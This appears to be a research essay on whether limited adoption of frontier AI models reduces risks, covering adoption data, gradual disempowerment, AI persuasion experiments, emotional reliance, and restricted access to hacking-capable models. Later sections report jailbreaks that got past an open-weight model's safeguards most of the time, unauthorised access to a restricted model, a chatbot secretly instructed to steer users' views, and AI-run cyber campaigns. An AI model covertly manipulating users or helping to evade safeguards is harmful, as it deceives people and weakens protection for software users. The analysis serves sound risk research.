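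Suppose 2% of surveyed firms use a tool in year 0 and 6% use it in year 3. A curve with a ceiling of 30% (*k* = 0.418, *t0* = 6.3 years) passes through both points, and so does one with a ceiling of 90% (*k* = 0.382, *t0* = 9.9 years).

| Year | Ceiling of 30% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 6 | 14.0% | 16.5% |
| 10 | 24.7% | 45.7% |
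| 15 | 29.2% | 78.7% |

One curve levels off with a minority of firms using the tool, while the other rises until nearly all of them do. The curves differ by less than a tenth of a point for the first three years, which no business survey could detect, and by only about one point in year 5.

This is because, long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the formula is much larger than the 1 beside it, so the share is approximately *L* × exp(*k*(*t* − *t0*)). Growth is then approximately exponential, and a higher ceiling with a later midpoint can produce the same curve. The data contain information about *L* only once growth begins to slow.

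Real adoption is even less orderly. Fitting the same two curves to Eurostat's cloud figures for 2014 (19%) and 2016 (21%) gives a 2025 forecast of 27% with the low ceiling and 32% with the high one. Exponential growth at the 2014–2016 rate, with no ceiling, gives 33%. The actual figure was 53%. Adoption sped up after 2016, perhaps partly because the pandemic pushed offices online, and nobody could have predicted that from the first two surveys. The legal news service Out-Law headlined its report on the 2014 figures *Cloud computing "yet to go mainstream", but statistics show increasing use*, which was accurate at the time but didn't indicate how much adoption would grow over the next decade.

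Countries with similar early adoption rates also diverged. In 2018, 27% of firms in Cyprus and 23% in Italy used the cloud. By 2025, Italy had reached 76%, while Cyprus was at 51%, slightly lower than in 2023. Bulgaria went from 8% to 18%, so the cloud is arguably still a niche tool there.

Current AI figures can't settle how long concentration will last either, especially for deep use of frontier models, which is at an earlier stage than AI use in general. Anyone who predicts that use will stay narrow permanently, or broaden by a given year, needs an argument about causes as well as a trend line.

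### How a niche tool reaches people who never buy it

A technology can have few direct customers and still affect almost everyone if those customers build it into what they sell. Microsoft reported in October that its clinical tools had automated work on 30 million patient encounters in three months, and that recruiters using its LinkedIn hiring assistant looked at 83% fewer profiles to find a qualified candidate. The patients and the rejected applicants did not buy these tools, and some may not know that AI was involved.

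Of all that AI models produce, code may spread furthest beyond the people who use them directly. AI agents now open more than a third of all pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. A baker who has never used a chatbot may have a till that runs on code an agent wrote, and failures can spread through shared software in the same way.

A product may not need a frontier model for long. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described how the consumer goods company Unilever built an automated system for taking orders and handling disputes, then installed a Microsoft model trained on records of the system's work. Frontier models might therefore shape many products but run in only a few. That would make it harder for safety researchers to know which model's flaws a product has inherited.

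Staff can also start using a tool at work without asking, as doctors have done with ChatGPT. Eurostat's figures suggest this could become much more common. In Greece, 49% of recent internet users had used generative AI in 2025, among the highest shares in the EU, but only 9% of Greek firms said they used AI, among the lowest. Much of that personal use will have been private, so the difference doesn't measure unofficial use at work, but some of those people probably use it there too.

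Company surveys often miss this. Many firms in the American cloud survey, especially large ones, answered "don't know". Zolas and colleagues suggest that the people filling in the form, usually financial analysts, had no reliable way of knowing what their coworkers used. Free chatbot accounts are even harder to detect because, unlike cloud subscriptions, they produce no invoice. Official figures may therefore understate how widespread AI use is, particularly light use.

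### Many buyers, few suppliers

The supply of cloud services stayed concentrated even as half of Europe's firms adopted them. Synergy Research Group estimated that in mid-2025 Amazon had about 30% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft about 20% and Google about 13%. Together, the three companies had more than 60% of the market nearly two decades after it began.

Wide adoption of AI would not by itself produce more makers of frontier models. It could even strengthen the existing ones, since revenue from more customers would pay for more data centres. This concentration helps safety work in one way, because safeguards built in by a handful of suppliers reach most users, however many there are, but flaws reach them too.

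The suppliers also depend on a few very large buyers. An analyst on Microsoft's October call put OpenAI at 11% of the company's revenue for the quarter. Nadella said he wanted a broad customer base, and that "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you" do not make a business. He has an interest in saying so, but his statement means at least one major supplier is trying to end the concentration.

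### Where AI may differ from the cloud

AI could spread faster because it needs little installation and, judging by Ramp's data, is getting cheaper. But Microsoft's finance chief said token prices in the July to September quarter were higher than the company had expected. Both can be true if customers switch back and forth between cheap models and expensive new ones, so falling prices may speed up adoption of AI in general more than adoption of the best models.

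Low barriers didn't make the cloud spread quickly either. When the Census Bureau asked American firms in 2019 what hindered their use of it, 54% said nothing did. Only 7% mentioned cost and 4% security, while three in ten said the technology wasn't relevant to their business. In Europe in 2014, the most common obstacle among non-users was not knowing enough about the cloud (42%), followed by fear of a security breach (37%). Chatbots have largely removed lack of knowledge as an obstacle to using AI. But a firm that sees no use for AI won't buy it just because it is cheap and easy to install.

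Delegation is the bigger difference. Moving email to rented servers doesn't change the work a firm does, but letting an agent approve refunds means deciding which refunds it can approve, who checks them and who is responsible for mistakes. Microsoft now sells software that limits what each agent can access, and agents that monitor other agents, which suggests that customers find this hard. Nadella called the spread of AI through large organisations "a decade-long thing". Someone selling the product has reason to predict faster adoption, but a long timeline would also help explain slow sales.

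The cloud data fit this view, since the services that required firms to rebuild something spread last. Survey answers in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau's 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption* (2025) also hint at it. Of the firms using cloud technology, 59% called it very important to their processes, while 58% of those using AI called it only somewhat important. These answers describe 2022, before most firms had tried a language model, so they are weak evidence about today's agents.

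Finally, cloud email has changed little since 2014, while frontier models keep improving. Nadella says that new Windows laptops can run last year's frontier models. If so, the abilities that only a few firms pay for in 2026 could be on most desks within a few years, but only a few firms would be using the frontier models of that time. Narrow adoption of the frontier could then last indefinitely even though each model eventually spreads, and each new generation would reach its heaviest users before almost anyone else had experience with it.

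## Which threats weaken when few people and firms use frontier models

Narrow adoption would weaken threats that need many users or an economy that depends on AI, but it would do little about threats that need only one capable model. It would most reduce the threat of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because institutions stop needing them. Mass persuasion and emotional reliance on chatbots also need many people, but cheap models are probably good enough for both, so limited use of frontier models would reduce these threats much less.

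### A test for each threat

How much a threat weakens depends on what it requires. The table lists five requirements to check, each with a threat that depends heavily on it.

| What the harm may depend on | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Would a tenth of the users mean about a tenth of the harm? | Customers using chatbots to write scam messages |
| Work delegated | Does the harm need people to stop checking the work? | An agent's small errors building up in a firm's accounts |
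| Privileges | What must the system be able to open, change or spend? | An agent deleting a company's database |
| Society's reliance | Who suffers if the system fails? | A fault in software that most hospitals run |
| Raw capability | Would a free or year-old model do? | Finding unknown flaws in well-tested software |

Narrow adoption reduces the number of users. It reduces society's reliance on the models less, since heavy users such as banks serve many other people. The few firms that use the models heavily could delegate as much to them, and grant them as many privileges, as they would under broad adoption, or more. The models would be less capable only if lower revenue slowed their development.

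Having fewer users reduces the expected number of misuse attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a million tries to cause serious harm with a frontier model each year. With 100 million users, there would be about 100 attempts a year. With 10,000 vetted users at the same rate, there would be about a 1% chance of even one attempt in a year.

Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance per year of a serious failure with a model it runs internally. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, and over ten years it rises to almost 40%. These chances don't depend on how many customers the developers have.

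Both calculations rest on assumptions that could easily be wrong. Attempts would fall as calculated only if the remaining users were no more dangerous than those who left. Vetting should make the remaining users safer, but weak demand might not. If 99 million people cancelled because they had no use for the model and all 100 attackers stayed, there would still be 100 attempts a year, now from one user in ten thousand. The developers' failures may also not be independent. If all five used the same flawed training method, they might all fail at once, which would make a failure less likely in any given year but much worse when it happened.

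### Choosing projects without knowing how use will develop

A funder who can't predict adoption can still compare projects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that research on keeping people influential in an automated economy would be worth 10 if frontier use became broad and 2 if it stayed narrow. Research on monitoring models inside AI companies would be worth 8 either way. If *q* is the probability of narrow use, the expected value of the research on the automated economy is

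10(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 10 − 8*q*

This is more than 8 only when *q* is below 25%. A funder who thought broad use three times as likely as narrow use would therefore value the two projects equally, while one who thought broad and narrow use equally likely would favor the monitoring research, by 8 to 6.

A funder would rarely put everything into one project, because the first few researchers on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the fiftieth. If broad use is likely but a decade away, some work on its harms can wait until researchers see how people use the models, whereas a failure inside an AI company could happen next year. But a country that wants a different tax system in ten years may need to start designing it now, because such work is slow.

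### Gradual disempowerment, step by step

Gradual disempowerment depends on widespread AI use more than almost any other threat. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with the sudden AI takeovers that safety researchers discuss more often. It can happen without any AI system rebelling or deceiving anyone.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today partly because they need people to do the work. People also have explicit means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, but their work gives them leverage even where their formal rights are weak. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, people would lose that leverage, and institutions could drift away from human interests without anyone deciding that they should.

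Firms replace workers with AI because their competitors are doing so. Kulveit and colleagues estimate that labour receives about 60% of American output and that consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it, so firms currently need people as both workers and customers. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and firms have less reason to make what most people want. People could become richer while controlling a smaller share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet their basic needs.

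*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart in which capable AI leads to widespread use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford necessities. If adoption stays narrow, most of the economy never reaches widespread use, so the later steps don't follow. Even among American firms that already use AI, very few say it has reduced employment.

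Narrow adoption could prevent disempowerment or only postpone it, depending on why firms don't use the models. If the models aren't worth the money, competition gives firms no reason to adopt them. If only rules hold firms back, every firm that could save money by replacing staff has a reason to lobby against those rules, and the pressure grows as the models improve.

Another version of the economic argument requires only light use of AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If the assistants shift the values expressed in a team's work, and such teams outcompete people working alone, important work could drift away from human values even while humans nominally do it. Narrow adoption is less reassuring here, since helping people with tasks is the most common way American firms use AI.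 But both conditions are quite uncertain, and an assistant that many people use lightly may not be a frontier model.

The cultural part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds up better if few people and firms use frontier models. They expect large amounts of AI-generated material to change which ideas spread, and they worry that some of it will exploit people's psychological weaknesses. A few studios or content farms could produce that material for millions of people who never use a model themselves.

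*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and treats culture as the point where disempowerment begins, because culture forms the values people use to govern the economy and the state. It claims that social media recommendation algorithms, which are primitive by current standards, have already radicalised politics and changed election results. It cites only one work for this, from 2014, which is thin support for such a large claim. It is hard to dispute the narrower point that software far behind the frontier can shape what millions of people see.

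States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies, and used AI for administration and policing, would need its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live off natural resources such as oil. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oil states can be generous to their citizens, but the worry is that they can also ignore them with little consequence.

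Under narrow adoption, most tax revenue would still come from people's work and spending, so governments would keep a strong reason to care whether people prosper. But a government is a single customer, so it could still replace its soldiers and officials with AI while most private firms carried on as before. That looks more like a route to a seizure of power by a small group than to a gradual loss of human influence.

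Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in each area to worsen losses in the others. For example, companies that don't need workers can use their wealth to influence laws and the media, and a government that doesn't need taxpayers has less reason to stop them. Most of these effects would be much weaker if people still had jobs and money to bargain with.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks the loops are less reliable than this even under broad adoption. He objects that scenarios of gradual decline include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out people's attempts to resist. In his view, a society that saw itself losing control would organise, and serious conflict would follow. He is probably right that people would resist, but it's harder to show that they would win. Their chances would be better under narrow adoption, where a strike could still shut down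 most industries. Jedlička also describes how the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, a danger that doesn't depend on adoption.

### Could a few automated firms be enough?

A small number of firms could in principle shift a lot of income without anyone else adopting frontier models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the sectors using these models heavily pay 15% of all wages and AI replaces half of their work. If the displaced workers found no other jobs and total output stayed the same, labour's share would fall from 60% of the economy to 55.5%. Replacing half the work in every sector would cut it to 30%. A loss of 4.5 points would be a disaster for many programmers and bankers, but employers would still need nearly everyone else.

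But the automated firms could grow much faster than the rest. If they started with 15% of output and grew by 20% a year while other firms grew by 2%, they would produce 47% of output after ten years. A survey that counted firms would show no change in adoption over that time.

That growth would depend on demand, though. Farming became vastly more productive during the twentieth century, but its share of rich economies shrank because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. Automated software and financial firms might run into the same limit if they sell mainly to people and ordinary businesses, but they might avoid it if they sell mainly to each other. Kulveit and colleagues discuss earlier work on a "production web", a group of automated companies that supply one another and need few human workers or customers.

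Some AI companies already buy a lot from each other, as OpenAI does from Microsoft. But this trade depends on investors who expect ordinary customers to pay for AI eventually, and many would presumably stop investing if use stayed narrow. A production web that never needed outside customers would require machines that run mines, factories and power stations as well as write code, which is far more than a niche software tool does.

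*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that the owners of AI could turn concentrated economic power into political power. Influence can shift faster than income, because a very profitable company can hire lobbyists or buy a newspaper even if it employs few people and most of the economy doesn't use its product. Under narrow adoption, this influence would look much like older forms of corporate power. Governments can use taxes and competition law against it, and they would still answer to a working population.

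### Mass persuasion

Narrow adoption would make one of the two ways AI can persuade large numbers of people harder. The owner of a chatbot can steer its users, but this only works at scale if the chatbot is popular. A campaign can also use a model to write to voters who have never opened a chatbot. Narrow adoption wouldn't prevent this, because only the campaign needs access to the model, along with a way to reach the voters.

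When researchers pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot, the conversations shift their views substantially. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The average persuasive conversation moved them by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that almost 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate.

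AI can also out-persuade professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. In a test with real money, professional fundraisers increased donations to Save the Children from a £1 bonus by about 7 pence compared with a control group, and AI increased them by 21 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 British adults, found that chatbots could also get people to sign real petitions.

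Most of AI's effect on opinions wears off. When Hackenburg, Wagner and their colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

All of these experiments ensure that participants have a persuasive conversation, which might not happen in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without guaranteeing such a conversation. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American registered voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it before an eight-week experiment began. They secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

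The hidden instructions shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). A single openly persuasive conversation shifted another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. Four in ten people in the hidden-instruction group never saw the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings for it. Those who did usually saw only a passing mention, and they weren't much more persuaded. People in the group also found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

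This is the best evidence so far on whether a company could quietly steer its users, and it suggests that reach is a serious obstacle. Velez and colleagues picked an issue on which people should be easy to move and paid them to chat at least ten times a week, so the effect could be even smaller in normal use. But they only gave the chatbot instructions. A company that trained its model to persuade might do better, and people may come to discuss politics with chatbots more often. In late September 2026, with midterm elections approaching, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

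Because the effect per person is so small, the number of users matters a great deal. Suppose that 100 million people vote and a chatbot's owner can change 1% of its users' votes. Velez and colleagues estimated a shift of that size for a yes-or-no vote on basic income, although their estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The owner would change 500,000 votes if half of the voters used the chatbot, but only 10,000 if 1% did. A change of 10,000 votes could still decide a very close election, but would rarely do so.

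Narrow adoption would not limit a campaign that contacts voters itself. Political campaigns already send billions of text messages per election cycle, and some reportedly use AI to hold conversations with voters. The obstacles are getting past spam filters and identity checks, and finding voters willing to argue with a stranger for 15 minutes, neither of which depends on how many firms use frontier models. If only the richest campaigns could afford the best models, narrow adoption might make elections less equal.

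### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Emotional reliance on chatbots grows with the number of people who use them and the time they spend doing so. It requires almost no system access, since a chatbot that can't open files can still be someone's main confidant.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed experiment on how this reliance develops. The researchers directly adjusted one model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

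Over the four weeks, people enjoyed the warm versions less but became more attached to them. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth, only 4 points more engaging. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations was about 6 points higher with the warm versions, and reliance on the model nearly 3 points higher. Four weeks of use had no detectable benefit for mental or social health.

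These are modest effects from a few minutes a day. Other research points to harm, but less clearly:

- Fortune (2026) reported on a month-long experiment in which people who discussed their personal stories with chatbots enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier than a control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.
- MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* describes a trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT. Heavy use went with more loneliness and less socialising, but lonely people may simply use chatbots more.
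- *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, for about a year. Those who kept using it for companionship tended to have lower well-being and less contact with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, so the result may not hold for the rest.

If these harms are real, even a small average effect could matter because so many people are exposed. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, which matched the British adult population, 33% had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year and 4% did so daily. Nationally, 4% would be roughly two million adults. Narrow adoption would prevent most of this harm only if those people stopped using chatbots altogether, but most of them probably don't need the best model.

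### When older and cheaper models are enough

Many harms don't need frontier models, which is the main objection to taking comfort from their limited use. Propagandists and companion apps can use older or smaller models, and people can become attached to these models just as easily.

The evidence for this is strongest for persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to its effect on opinions. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size but with different later training differed by 3.5 points. The researchers then had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

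That version of GPT-4o is now more than two years old, so the experiment doesn't prove that a small model could match the ones that beat champion debaters. But those models seem to have won largely through speed and volume. They wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made far more factual claims. A model limited to human speed and length did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Small models also write quickly, so they probably have much of the same advantage.

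Smaller models may be less truthful, however. Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models made more accurate claims than smaller ones with the same chat training, although some of the most advanced commercial models were no more accurate than small ones. If the best models stay niche, the public could therefore end up using models that are almost as persuasive but more often wrong.

Companionship seems to need even less capability. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study became attached to versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from 2024. They also preferred moderate warmth to extreme warmth, so the right tone may matter more to a companion app than a more capable model.

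Replacing workers takes a more reliable model than persuasion or emotional reliance does, because a model that often makes mistakes can't do most jobs without someone checking it. Keeping frontier models niche should therefore slow gradual disempowerment more than it slows the other two threats. But a model doesn't have to be the best available to replace a call-centre worker, and cheaper models soon catch up with the frontier. Most of the delay would come from firms being slow to reorganise around AI of any kind, and little from frontier models staying niche.

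## Misuse when access is limited to approved organisations

Restricting a dangerous model to vetted users keeps beginners away fairly well, delays skilled attackers by a few months, and is least effective against thieves. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, outsiders gained access on the first day, and less than five months later a Chinese company released a model with similar hacking abilities for anyone to download. Between the two releases, the approved organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. If only approved firms had frontier models, safety work would need to shift from training models to refuse towards securing the models and fixing software quickly.

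### Who misuses a model

A novice attacker needs access to a model that can do most of the work. If only approved organisations can open an account, a teenager who wants to shut down a school's network but can't program has to fall back on public models. The earlier illustration, in which 10,000 vetted users were unlikely to make even one attempt a year, applies mostly to novices like this.

Skilled attackers already know how to break in, and AI lets them do it faster and in more places. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most organised cybercrime, but that AI agents running privately could help with many tasks at once. A good model is enough for such attackers, even if they would prefer the best one. In autumn 2025, months before Mythos Preview came out, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign run almost entirely by AI,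 according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). In August 2026, researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Insiders and thieves can misuse a model even if it isn't open to the public. An engineer at an approved bank, for example, might use the bank's account to look for a way into a rival's systems. A thief could use someone else's access or copy the model's weights, which are its trained parameters. Restricting access may encourage theft, because people who can't buy the model have more reason to steal it.

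### From 50 organisations to everyone

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that was unusually good at writing exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break in. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes Anthropic's comparison with its earlier model Opus 4.6. Working from flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

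On 7 April, Anthropic gave the model to 12 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. It offered $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people.

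In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that it knew of no developer, including itself, that had built them. One week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Fable 5 automatically passed risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8.

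Anthropic wanted strong, precise safeguards, but the first version seems to have given up some precision. The company's head of product management told Axios that some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model. Anthropic later changed the biology safeguards to reduce how much harmless work they blocked, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. Approved users got Mythos 5 with some of the safeguards lifted, though a government order kept both models offline for part of June.

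The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are one model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two verification programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2. The safeguards seem to have little effect on ordinary users. On one test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and the difference came from tasks that triggered the safeguards.

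This arrangement is much less restrictive than the one in April, which kept the whole model from nearly everyone, including people who might have wanted it to do their accounts. Vetted access therefore doesn't have to make frontier models niche, but it would if developers or governments went back to restricting whole models, perhaps because someone found a reliable way around the public version's safeguards.

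### Unauthorised access on the first day

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), citing Bloomberg in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports that a handful of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, after access controls failed at one of the company's outside vendors. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through the vendor's environment. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access about two weeks later.

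David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must have obtained the model, but his only evidence was how easily the group had got in.

Lindner's first point becomes more serious as the programme grows. As a hypothetical example, if 50 organisations each let 100 people use a model, and each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking access in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 39%. With 200 organisations, it is about 86%. A developer that wants to help more defenders has to accept more leaks or make each one less damaging.

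If an outsider has only borrowed access, the developer can limit the damage by cutting them off and checking its records to see what they did. It can do neither if someone copies the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that developers of open-weight models permanently lose the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can remove the safeguards. The same would be true of stolen weights, but the theft might also stay secret, in which case defenders would think they had months to prepare when an attacker already had the model.

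Stolen weights lose much of their value once a free model catches up. An ordinary criminal could wait for that model, but an intelligence agency might benefit greatly from a six-month lead. It would keep that lead if it could steal each new model as it appeared.

### How much a novice gains

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues studied 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a biological attacker also needs practical know-how.

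The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it is less reassuring about current ones. It could also have missed a moderate effect. If half the participants had AI and 10% of those without it finished the tasks, a trial of this size would reliably detect an improvement only if AI raised the success rate to about 27%.

Anthropic has been more cautious about its newer models. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), it treated the model as having reached its lower risk threshold, for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

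These judgements don't contradict the trial. A developer has to choose its precautions before anyone has run a laboratory trial with its new model, so it makes sense to assume the model is more helpful than the evidence shows. Newer models may also help trained biologists more than beginners. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a protein design test, but a beginner who can't keep cells alive in a dish would have little use for a protein design.

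Novices may gain more from AI in hacking, because an agent can do much of the computer work itself instead of explaining it. But Lambert points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that finding an exploit is only one step of an attack. Lindner expects people with some technical background to benefit, because AI handles the parts that used to stop them or take too long.

### How many months restriction buys

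Restricting access to a model can delay misuse until anyone can download one that is about as good. Estimates of that delay range from about three to seven months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate of the lag between open-weight and closed models. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and its score on an index of general ability matched one that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. For hacking, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a note by Barry from the research group Epoch AI, estimated a lag of six to seven months in October.

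Estimates from earlier in the year don't show a consistently longer lag in cybersecurity. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model was similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, but its hacking skills were similar to those of a closed model from February 2026. AISI also tested its hacking skills and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average general lag of four months for early 2026.

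| Estimate | Ability tested | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The October and December estimates differ partly because they cover different models. The best open-weight model for hacking in Epoch's estimate was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and Moonshot didn't release K3.1 Pro's weights until 4 November. Even for a single model, the lag depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later.

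Progress in hacking has also been uneven. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing. Open-weight developers needed time to match those jumps, regardless of how their models' general ability was changing.

Developers can also hold back just one ability. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security-related training data before releasing the model's weights. A version trained with the data solved 90.5% of Moonshot's exploit tasks, while the released version solved 81.0%. Removing such data could make the lag in hacking longer than the general lag in future, but it can't explain an estimate made before the model's release.

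The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public data, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, knowingly or not. An average lag can also hide large gaps on the hardest tasks. TechInformed reports a government comparison in which Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, took control of the program in none of 41 tests on a component of the Chrome browser. The most capable models in the comparison did so in 20 on average.

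The American closed models in that comparison had their safeguards switched off, unlike the versions sold to the public. An attacker who can't get around those safeguards may therefore find an open-weight model more useful than a more capable closed one. That attacker's best available hacking tool improves mainly when someone releases a better open-weight model.

How long Mythos Preview's head start lasted depends on the test used. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a free model, in August, less than five months after the preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits on its own. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 still trailed slightly on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October, with 160 points to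 Mythos Preview's 165. The head start therefore lasted less than five months if the test is whether a free model can build such exploits, and more than six if a free model has to match Mythos Preview's score.

In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. One, GLM-5.3, arrived in less than three months, with weights that anyone could download. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic was testing a competitor's product, and more elaborate techniques might work on Claude. But AISI also found that safeguards were barely an obstacle when it tested earlier open-weight models.

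None of these estimates shows how long restriction would delay biological misuse, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. A head start may also be less useful in biology, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

### How defenders used the time

The defensive argument for restricting access is that a few organisations can repair software that very many people use. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, and Anthropic found a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system. Willison, who wasn't an approved partner, thought it reasonable for trusted teams to get extra time.

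The time before a comparable open-weight model arrives has to be long enough to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix onto people's computers. Suppose a company finds a flaw in week 4 and fixes it by week 12, and most users install the update by week 20. If the open-weight model arrives after six months, most computers no longer have the flaw, but if it arrives after three, attackers have about seven weeks to use it.

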